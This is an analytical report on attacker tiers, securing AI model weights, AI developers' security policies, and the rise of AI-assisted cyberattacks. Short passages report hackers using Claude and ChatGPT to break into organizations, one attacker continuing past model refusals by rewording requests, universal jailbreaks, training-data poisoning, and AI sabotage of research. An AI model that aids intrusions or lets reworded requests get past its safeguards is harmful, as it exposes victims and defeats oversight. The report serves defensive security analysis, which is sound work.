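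Defenders of the split could also say that Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider are not-Mossad, and that their victims had done the basics badly. This is partly right, since Adkins and colleagues recommend dealing with simple things like two-factor authentication before worrying about exotic attacks, and many of the review board's recommendations are better versions of familiar precautions. But stricter help-desk checks and two-person approval go well beyond a good password. If "the basics" includes every measure that would have stopped an attacker other than the Mossad, claim A is true by definition and no longer helps anyone decide when to stop adding defences.

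The one-in-a-million figure is an average. A few people face far more risk, and many of them can tell that they do. Someone who leaves a violent partner, or takes a job working on a cryptocurrency exchange's wallets, can go from well below the break-even rate to well above it in a day.

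## RAND's five tiers and the protection of AI models

A company that trains leading AI models can lose far more in one theft than the company in the break-even example. Thieves would most want a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

RAND's 2024 study of model theft uses five grades of attack instead of two kinds of attacker and pairs each grade with a level of defense. Experts interviewed for it also judged which defenses would stop which attacks, so the study is one of the most direct tests of Mickens's split.

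### What a thief gets

Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, data and research. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who has the weights avoids almost all of the training expense. The thief still needs chips to run the model and has to know its architecture, meaning how the weights fit together, but may be able to work this out from the weights.

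A developer whose model is stolen can't monitor or restrict what the thief does with the copy. Someone whose email account is hacked can change the password, but the developer can't take the copy back. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked.

The earlier formula, p × v > c, gives a rough idea of who would attempt a theft. If the weights are worth $78 million to a thief, a $1 million operation pays when its chance of success is above 1.3%, and a $10 million operation when it is above 13%. A $1 billion operation could never pay. A government would spend that much only if the model were worth far more to it than the cost of training, for example because it gave the country a military advantage.

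Research ideas are also worth stealing. A RAND follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that between 2012 and 2023 better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An important idea may fit into a few sentences and leak through an overheard phone call, while weights can take up terabytes and sit on a few guarded servers. But an idea helps only those with the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights work right away.

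### Five grades of attack

RAND calls its grades operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the definitions unchanged.

| Grade | People and time | Budget | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional experience, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
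| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Famous criminal groups, terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, one year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

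The tiers describe operations, so one organization can operate at several of them. A capable gang that sends out untargeted attacks is working at OC2. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The Mossad, too, would presumably devote far more resources to some targets than to others.

The budget grows by a factor of 10 from OC1 to OC2, 100 from OC2 to OC3, 10 from OC3 to OC4, and 100 from OC4 to OC5. The step from OC3 to OC4, which separates criminals from intelligence agencies, is one of the two smaller increases, though it ought to be the largest if attackers really fell into two groups.

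There is no gap in labor there either. If "several" means four days at OC1, four weeks at OC2 and four months at OC3, and an OC5 operation lasts two years, the five tiers take about 4, 20, 800, 25,000 and 500,000 days of work. The work therefore increases by factors of 5, 40, 31 and 20 from one tier to the next. RAND chose these round numbers and describes the tiers as points on a continuum, so they don't prove that no gap exists, but they do show that RAND could describe the whole range of attackers without one.

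The clearest change at OC4 is that attackers get help from a state, such as legal cover and access to intercepted communications. The $115 million in ransoms that prosecutors tied to two members of Scattered Spider would cover 11 OC4 budgets, but it wouldn't buy a tap on an undersea cable or protection from arrest.

Dividing RAND's five tiers into two groups causes problems wherever the line falls. If it falls just below OC4, the "ordinary" group includes both a hobbyist with $1,000 and a ten-person gang with $1 million, and a good password won't reliably stop the gang. If it falls just below OC3, the gang is grouped with the intelligence agencies as an attacker that nothing can stop. In both cases, the top group includes both $10 million and $1 billion operations, although a company might be able to stop the cheaper one.

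### Five levels of defense

Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, is meant to withstand the attack grade with the same number. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|
| SL1 | A second login factor, fairly frequent updates, access limited to what each job needs |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, security keys for sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
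| SL3 | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying them difficult, a program to catch insiders |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, strict control of which software may run |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources |

RAND describes SL2 as the fundamentals and current best practice, applied everywhere. Not every AI developer has reached this level. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights, though this would probably become less common.

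RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through them all would be 25% at SL3, 6% at SL4 and 0.4% at SL5. Real layers are rarely so independent, because a single insider or zero-day may defeat several at once.

The limit on outgoing data could work even against an attacker who has already broken in. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the hardware lets out only 10 kilobytes per second. Copying them out would take more than three years. But a token is about four bytes of text, so the same limit would allow only about 2,500 tokens per second for all users combined. A popular service that sends out a million tokens per second needs 4 megabytes per second, and at that speed an intruder could copy the weights in about three days.

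This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so much about output limits. Some thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate use. Based on the arithmetic, such a limit seems much more promising for a model that a few researchers use than for one that serves the public.

### Do the experts see a divide?

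Eight of the 38 attack routes are probably feasible only for OC4 and OC5, which is good evidence for some kind of divide. A company that worries only about criminals can ignore those eight. The divide may be wider than the count suggests, because RAND's experts rated each route from 1 to 5 and RAND counted anything above 1 as feasible. A route therefore counts as feasible for criminals even if the best criminal gang would seldom manage it and an agency would nearly always succeed.

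OC3 is harder to fit into the split because it includes attackers with almost nothing in common. A ten-person gang has money and skill but starts outside the company, while a disgruntled researcher may have neither but can already use the model. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although only some of the measures are the same.

SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. So a company could adopt every best practice in SL2 and still lose its model weights to one employee.

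Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts about ways to steal research ideas and compiled a list of 44. The experts considered several feasible for every attacker from OC1 to OC5, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, and tricking staff. These routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill, so basic security matters even against states.

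RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some believed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which is claim B almost word for word. Others believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Claim B is therefore a respectable position among specialists, but far from a consensus.

The experts' professional backgrounds may explain part of their disagreement. In the 2026 study, some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money, while most experts from intelligence considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts have probably seen more of these attacks, but they are also used to workplaces where such precautions are normal. Outsiders have little evidence to check either view.

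### How AI companies draw the line

Several AI companies have published policies that tie their precautions to what their models can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 security standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programs that target Anthropic specifically and a small number of other groups with similar resources. This is close to Mickens's split, with the line drawn between OC3 and OC4, except that a state's bulk phishing counts as an ordinary attack.

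In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the security measures it planned for ASL-3. Employees would get only temporary access to the model weights, after giving a reason, getting approval and logging in with a hardware device. Anthropic also planned to put fake weights on its systems that would set off an alarm if anyone touched them.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard, which already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting an unrestricted model, which seemed more likely through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's safeguards on almost any request) than through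 theft. Few employees could steal the weights in any case. For automated AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the AI itself.

This is sensible in that Anthropic starts from the harm it wants to prevent and then works out which attackers could cause it. However, a single insider who steals the weights and posts them online could give everybody an unrestricted model, which is the outcome Anthropic was worried about. The exclusion also makes ASL-3 weaker than RAND's SL3 against insiders, since SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as senior as a leading researcher. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats sophisticated insiders as a main threat to AI data centers, alongside states.

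Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at ASL-3 or better | Prevent opportunistic theft of weights |
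| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security of roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Experimental security projects, and AI review of logs from all critical development work | Security of roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders with full access, including the chief executive |

Anthropic thinks the most dangerous models need protection against leading intelligence agencies, but it doesn't promise to provide that protection by itself. Its reason is a collective action problem. If a careful company stopped to improve its security while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The personal post *Responsible Scaling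 Policy v3* points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, so this promise was weaker than it looked. The new promise is even weaker, though probably more honest about what competition will allow.

The recommendations also sort attackers by whether they have joined a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Developers would have to defend against the strongest plausible attacker outside the regime. Members would no longer count as threats to one another's model weights, so developers could drop even a powerful rival from their threat model if it joined and its compliance could be verified.

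Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe attackers less precisely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the descriptions in 12 developers' policies as of April 2026. Google DeepMind's description, from September 2025, uses RAND's grades. The company argues that the people whom a model would help most with chemical or biological weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as an OC3 group. This resembles Anthropic's argument about insiders and has the same weakness, because a more capable thief could steal the weights and sell or publish them.

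OpenAI's April 2025 policy mentions novices with a basic technical background, terrorists and "professional hackers," among others. Zhang's collection covers people who might misuse a model, so these labels don't necessarily describe the thieves that OpenAI defends against. They would be hard to use for that purpose anyway, because a professional hacker could be one person with $10,000 or part of a team with $1 million, and RAND recommends quite different defenses for the two. Four of the 12 developers describe no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks.

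### Building for the top tier

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A company using standard products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. But RAND left out measures that needed new scientific research or might prove impossible, so most of the remaining work was engineering.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025, is trying to do that work. It wants leading AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in March and concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialized chips. The contributors thanked in the draft include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic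 and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

The draft design has a network with no connection to the outside world. Even more restricted areas inside it, called "weight enclaves," hold the models. Each enclave occupies a single building, runs only software that the company has tested and signed, and has a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Links between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one flawed or sabotaged product doesn't expose the traffic. The buildings follow many of the rules for rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence, including shielding against stray signals.

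Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic's policy recommends roughly SL4 for the same situation, even though the policy is meant to stop attackers backed by "top-tier states." By RAND's definitions, SL4 withstands the standard operations of such states but not their top-priority ones. A model that could automate AI research seems likely to become a top priority, so the Task Force's choice fits RAND's scale better.

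Current chips are one obstacle. A chip that runs a model has to hold the weights unencrypted while it works on them. Thiergart and colleagues want the chip to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or has physical access to the chip. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of this protection depends on the computer's main processor, and manufacturers generally don't claim that their chips can withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to reach a finished chip, so AI companies would have to start negotiating with suppliers well before they need the features.

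A more limited version of SL5 might come sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for data centers that run trained models but don't train new ones. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, some connected by data diodes, which physically limit data to moving in one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components do what they should and nothing else.

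RAND believes that such a data center can be built today with proven technology. This is consistent with its 2024 conclusion, which was about connected systems made from standard products. The new design reaches SL5 through limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on who may enter. These remove much of what makes a commercial AI service useful, so RAND recommends the design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND proposes detailed design and prototypes next, so its claim has yet to be tested by building the data center and trying to break into it.

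### What the defenses cost researchers

The more demanding levels would change how people work. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impossible. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running. If the isolated system breaks down, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault, however urgent the repair.

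Protecting ideas would be more intrusive, because people carry them around in their heads. For protection against OC4 attackers, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest measures such as:

- requiring employees to report certain personal relationships
- making them take vacations, so that someone else does their job and may notice irregularities
- reviewing what they post on social media
- restricting international travel and allowing remote work only from approved places

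At RAND's highest security level, employees would do no sensitive work from home and might live on site.

The highest level would also bar anyone in one of the most sensitive research groups from working in another, which limits what a single spy can steal. Suppose a company has five important secrets and 100 researchers. If everyone knows all five, one spy can steal them all, but if each secret belongs to a separate group of 20, a spy can steal only one. However, research often advances when somebody combines ideas from different projects, and under this rule nobody could combine those five. This might slow the company's work enough that it loses its lead even if nothing is stolen.

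Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the experts generally accepted both the need for strong security and these costs, whichever they stressed, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption. Smaller organizations face the same expected-loss question, but here the potential loss is much larger and estimates of how often the attack will come are even less reliable.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) begin their own design for an AI data center by identifying the losses its owner can't accept, and only then consider particular attackers. The trade-offs they list include availability, connections to other systems and the presence of people. This approach lets a company decide how much convenience it would give up to protect the weights before it estimates how capable an attacker like the Mossad is.

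### Government help and remaining doubts

Companies probably can't reach SL5 alone. A private employer can interview applicants and their references, but it lacks a government's powers to investigate them. Thiergart and colleagues call their five-grade vetting system the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances, but leave open whether it would be good enough. If it isn't, companies might need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. RAND also expects the full set of SL5 measures to require help from national security agencies.

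RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. It warns that security is much harder in countries whose intelligence services have used state power against domestic targets. An isolated network does little to protect a model from a government that can legally order the company to hand it over, much as a strong password did nothing to protect data from Prism.

Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge two technical problems. Training data has to come into the isolated network from outside, and attackers could hide material in it that corrupts the model. Nobody can yet reliably detect such material when a sophisticated attacker has prepared it. It is also unclear whether encryption devices can protect long-distance links from a state. If they can't, a company that trains one model across several sites might have to carry updates between buildings on physical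 drives, perhaps once a day, which could make this kind of training impractical.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers on their present course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an assessment that neither existing data centers nor AI companies could prevent a state from stealing model weights.

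Claim B is probably right about OC5 attacks on AI companies for now, given the defenses that companies have built so far. It is much less convincing about the defenses they could ever build. SL5 means only that a system could "plausibly" stop "most" top-priority operations, so even a company that reached it would leave an agency some chance of getting in.

SL4 may matter more in the meantime. If a leading state runs 100 OC4 operations and five OC5 operations a year, SL4 should usually stop the OC4 operations, which are about 95% of the total. To steal from a company with SL4 security, the state would probably have to make the theft one of its five top priorities and give up something else. Most companies would therefore be nearly safe, but the developer of the world's most capable model can't count on this, since its weights could easily be among the five things a rival government wants most.

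## What changes when ordinary attackers use AI

In RAND's grades, attackers' skill and money rise together, from a lone hobbyist with $1,000 to teams of professionals with $1 million or more. AI weakens that link because someone with little money or training can now download or rent part of the skill. If the link broke completely, ordinary attackers could do what intelligence agencies do, and Mickens's two tiers would merge. How much the link weakens depends on which parts of an attack AI lets people carry out with less skill or money.

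### What AI supplies and what it doesn't

Finding unknown software flaws used to take skilled people a long time, and turning a difficult flaw into an exploit could take them days or weeks. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that researchers have used AI models to write sophisticated exploits in hours. This matters most for mass attackers, because AI does much of the upfront work that Allodi and colleagues thought made them slow to exploit new flaws.

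AI also writes more convincing messages. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites Microsoft's finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on an AI-written phishing email as on a traditional one.

Cheap research on victims could undo part of Herley's argument about targeted attacks. In his example, an attacker who needs one success in every 20 attempts has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. If AI cut the cost of each attempt by 99%, one success in 2,000 attempts would be enough. The sign would then have to be only about five times as common, so a job title might be enough. Attacks that used to take work on each victim would become almost as scalable as spam.

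An agency's other advantages have little to do with technical skill. AI can't give a criminal a tap on an undersea cable or the legal power to demand someone's email from Google, and it can't recruit a trusted saleswoman to sell pagers to Hezbollah.

| Input to an attack | What AI changes |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws and writing exploits | Much cheaper and faster |
| Tailoring messages | Much cheaper, and more people click |
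| Working on many victims at once | One person can do more of a team's work |
| Posing as an employee | Easier, at least for remote jobs |
| Staying unnoticed | Little help so far |
| Legal cover, human agents, physical entry, control of networks | Nothing |

Posing as an employee, which gets an outsider an insider's login without recruiting anyone at the company, is the least obvious of these. CSIS describes North Koreans who get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false names. They use AI to fake photos, disguise their faces in video interviews and do the programming for three or four jobs at once.

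### The first cases

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers, probably working for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. People chose the targets and built the system that steered the AI, and the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Most of the attacks failed. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) takes this as evidence that AI makes attackers more efficient but not more effective. The hackers relied almost entirely on publicly available tools, which well-equipped defenders can detect, and Claude sometimes invented login details.

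A low success rate matters less to attackers who don't need to breach a particular target, though. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, a group that wants one specific organization will usually fail, but a group that would accept any of 30 has a 96% chance of getting into at least one. These hackers also probably had state backing, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary criminals.

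The next well-known case involved a much smaller attacker. Around the start of 2026, one hacker or a small group (accounts differ) used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government bodies and steal about 150 gigabytes of data. According to IAPS, the attacker got into hundreds of internal servers in less than two months. CSIS emphasizes that a capable operator directed every stage of the break-in. Maschmeyer adds that this took more than 1,000 prompts, and that a group called Chronus had stolen over 15 times as much data from the Mexican government a month earlier without AI. So AI wasn't necessary for a theft of this size. It may still have saved a lot of labor, but nobody has published how many hours each attack took.

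*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a less skilled attacker, a young man in Ethiopia who used AI to help hack at least 14 companies. Researchers at OALABS obtained his working files from a server he had taken over. He often gave only vague instructions and left the AI to work out the technical details. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models he used flagged his requests only ten times in total, and he could continue by rewording them. AI made him a better hacker but no more careful. He edited his résumé on the hacked server, which gave the researchers his full name, location and education history.

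### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Two months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had found just over 500 in open-source software. For most of 2025, reports of flaws discovered by AI had involved numbers in the single or double digits.

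Mythos Preview could also exploit the flaws it found. In one test, it combined four flaws to break out of a web browser and gain greater control of the computer. Anthropic thought this would have taken experts weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. It failed a separate test that simulated industrial control systems.

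Running Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as running Opus 4.6. IAPS doubted that independent researchers would spend thousands of dollars on computing to report flaws for little or no reward. But for a criminal, that sum is very little compared with the market price of an iPhone exploit chain, although a search might not find one.

Anthropic initially gave the model only to selected organizations, mainly large technology companies, so that they could find and fix flaws first. On June 22, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) said in a joint statement that they expected advanced AI to transform both attack and defense within months. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) calls the joint statement rare.

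### How long the head start lasts

Restricting a model delays criminals only until they can get an equally good one elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Those models date from March or April, around the time of the Mythos Preview announcement.

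The gap in general ability is about half as long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 93 days in early December.

Six months is useful to a company that can fix its software in that time. But criminals can benefit from AI without waiting for the newest abilities. Uren thinks that by June the hacker in Ethiopia could have done the same with an open-weight model on his own computer, because routine hacking no longer needs the best models. Some attackers also buy access to closed models from illegal resellers.

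### The rise in attacks in fall 2026

For several months after the Five Eyes warning, there was little sign of the predicted attacks. US agencies did warn in August that hackers were using AI-written tools and known flaws to attack the devices that control pumps and other industrial equipment (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). But in September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers were releasing fixes at record rates and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

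October brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that some people called it "Black October." Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought the cyber risks of AI had started to materialize, but also saw the disclosures as a sign that people were working harder to find and fix flaws. As of November 3, British officials had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws discovered.

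Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, because victims take time to report attacks and a marked rise in attacks can still be smaller than the rise in discovered flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally built to test defenses, with cheap open models or resold access. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one such program, ARTEX.

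On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, governments and police forces around the world since at least October. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). These descriptions don't include a count, so the public can't tell whether such attacks have risen by 20% or tenfold.

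### Does everyone now have an agency's powers?

In none of the cases above did a small group get into a well-defended network using flaws nobody knew about and stay hidden. Such break-ins should be happening if Gambit, the security startup that discovered the Mexican theft, is right that AI gives a motivated individual "the operational leverage of a nation-state." Maschmeyer also objects that an agency's strength comes largely from its organization and resources, which a chatbot doesn't replace.

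The best evidence for Gambit's view is a laboratory test described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). With advice from the NCSC, AISI built a simulated company network with much stronger security than the one Mythos Preview had broken into in April, and didn't plant any route in. The two OpenAI models, with their safeguards turned off, took control of the network's research section in every run they completed by running experiments and building their own tools. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

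*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. RAND's OC1 attacker has $1,000, enough for five such runs.

That is a remarkable price, but the network had automated protection software and no security staff, so the test didn't show whether the models could avoid being caught. Some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network also had no cloud services or real users, unlike most company networks. The NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

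The test is still strong evidence that technical skill is becoming easier to obtain. The NCSC expects open models to have similar abilities during 2027. By then, an ordinary attacker might match an agency's technical staff on some tasks, but would still have no moles, cable taps or protection from arrest.

### Does the middle gain most?

CSIS expects AI to help intermediate attackers most, such as the ransomware gang Akira and North Korea's hackers. They know enough to spot an AI model's mistakes, but they used to lack the people to attack many targets quickly. Leading states could already do most of what AI offers, and amateurs can't tell when its code is wrong. The ransomware group FunkSec, for example, used AI for parts of its code, and CSIS notes that such software often contains serious errors.

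If CSIS is right, capable gangs should be pulling ahead of amateurs and catching up with the best state hackers. The Mexican case fits because the operator was skilled. The hacker in Ethiopia fits less well, and Maschmeyer expects the biggest change at the low end. CSIS relies heavily on an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike, and that assessment is closer to an informed forecast than a measurement. It also describes models that needed an expert to check their work, and that need is shrinking as the models improve.

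Even a modest gain for intermediate attackers could change how much a company should spend on security. In the earlier example, the extra measures broke even at 0.02 attempts a year by an intermediate attacker. If AI lets the same gangs attack five times as many companies, a company that used to expect 0.005 attempts a year would expect 0.025 and should buy the measures, even if the gangs are no better at getting in.

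### Are these the same attacks, only faster?

The NCSC takes the most cautious view. It found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited this fall, and thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. The automated tools search more thoroughly than people and can run continuously, but they are noisy and easy to detect. The FBI similarly describes attacks that link several small configuration mistakes to gain administrator privileges (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

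On this view, attacks should increase mainly against organizations that have neglected basic security. The public evidence so far fits this view better than the other two. In 2025, the NCSC also forecast that AI would bring more attacks on unpatched systems by 2027.

However, the NCSC can only count the attacks that somebody notices, and it warns that future tools may be harder to detect. On December 1, after AISI's test, it said that the latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely," break into some British companies' networks, particularly those that don't meet its security standards.

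The NCSC's view is also compatible with CSIS's, since the NCSC's is about how attackers get in and CSIS's is about who benefits. The attacks so far contradict only Gambit's view.

### When prompt updating means hours

Claim A changes even if AI only makes attacks faster, because one of the basic precautions is prompt updating, and how quickly a company must update depends on how quickly attackers act. IAPS cites data showing that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. Verizon found that the median organization took 43 days to fix flaws on the US government's list. The table shows how long a company is exposed if attackers take the average time to exploit a flaw.

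| Attackers' average time | Company takes 43 days to fix | Company takes 7 days | Company takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 years (2018) | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| 23 days (2025) | 20 days | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| 20 hours (April 2026) | 42 days | 6 days | 4 hours |

A company that fixed every flaw within a week would have been ahead of the average attacker in 2025 but nearly a week behind in 2026. The change is probably smaller than these averages suggest, because they cover only flaws that attackers have exploited. If the data group flaws by year of disclosure, the 2026 average doesn't yet include a flaw disclosed that year but first exploited in 2028. IAPS thinks AI is probably one cause of the drop in attackers' average time to exploit a flaw, but doesn't attribute all of it to AI.

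Even users who install updates immediately can be attacked before a fix reaches them. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so a security fix can become public before users receive the update that contains it. Anyone who studies the fix can work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. An attacker who makes $100 per victim would recover that cost after ten victims, and Firefox has over 200 million users. Only Mozilla can close this gap, by releasing the updates sooner.

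The NCSC now wants organizations to patch systems that face the internet within hours rather than days. Few could do this for everything they run. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of many servers' operating systems, fixed more than 1,000 flaws in one month this fall, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Each company has to check which ones affect it. In a 2024 survey of organizations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed updates at least monthly, and nearly half cited worries about downtime.

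The NCSC therefore puts more emphasis on reducing the number of systems that need urgent patches. It tells organizations to take anything off the internet that doesn't need to be there, and to replace or disconnect old systems that they can't update. This is still basic advice, but it takes much more work than choosing a good password.

Login protections have lost less of their value. In the earlier example of a five-cent attack on victims worth $100 each, a good defense cut the success rate to 0.002%. If AI makes the messages 4.5 times as successful, that rises to 0.009%. The attacker earns an average of 0.9 cents per attempt, so the attack loses money unless each attempt costs less than that. AI might well bring the cost of a simple email that low. Passkeys still don't work on a fake site, however well AI writes the message that leads there.

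The advice for individuals has hardly changed. Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still recommends updates, unique passwords and a second login factor. Phones and browsers can update automatically, so most people don't need a faster routine for installing updates.

### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws and fix them. A software maker that removes a flaw before release protects thousands of organizations that would otherwise have to patch it. Companies can also test their own networks much more often. At AISI's median price of $168, a monthly test would cost about $2,000 a year in computing, although fixing the flaws it found could cost far more.

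Maschmeyer expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. Attackers have to deceive people and systems, while defenders mostly have to detect attackers, and AI models are better at detection than deception. Large organizations also have more data for the models to learn from. Maschmeyer also thinks the models are inherently unoriginal. AISI's test counts against this, since the models invented techniques to get past strong defenses. The test didn't cover deception, because there was no one to deceive.

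Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Attackers can let an AI act freely on somebody else's network without worrying much about what it breaks, while a company can't take that risk with its own. Chismon doesn't think autonomous defenses are mature enough to rely on.

The FBI distinguishes between actions that a company can undo and those it can't. It recommends that software revoke stolen logins and isolate infected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterward. The fastest run in AISI's test took only 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a company that first looks at its alarms the next morning could be too late. Payments should still need a person's approval, because locking out an innocent employee for an hour is a smaller problem than a mistaken payment that may never be recovered.

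Some defenders have better access to AI than others. When Anthropic launched its program for sharing Mythos Preview, it offered $100 million in usage credits, mainly to large companies, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. IAPS worries that volunteers who maintain widely used free software will fall behind, along with makers of industrial equipment, who seemed to be largely missing from the program.

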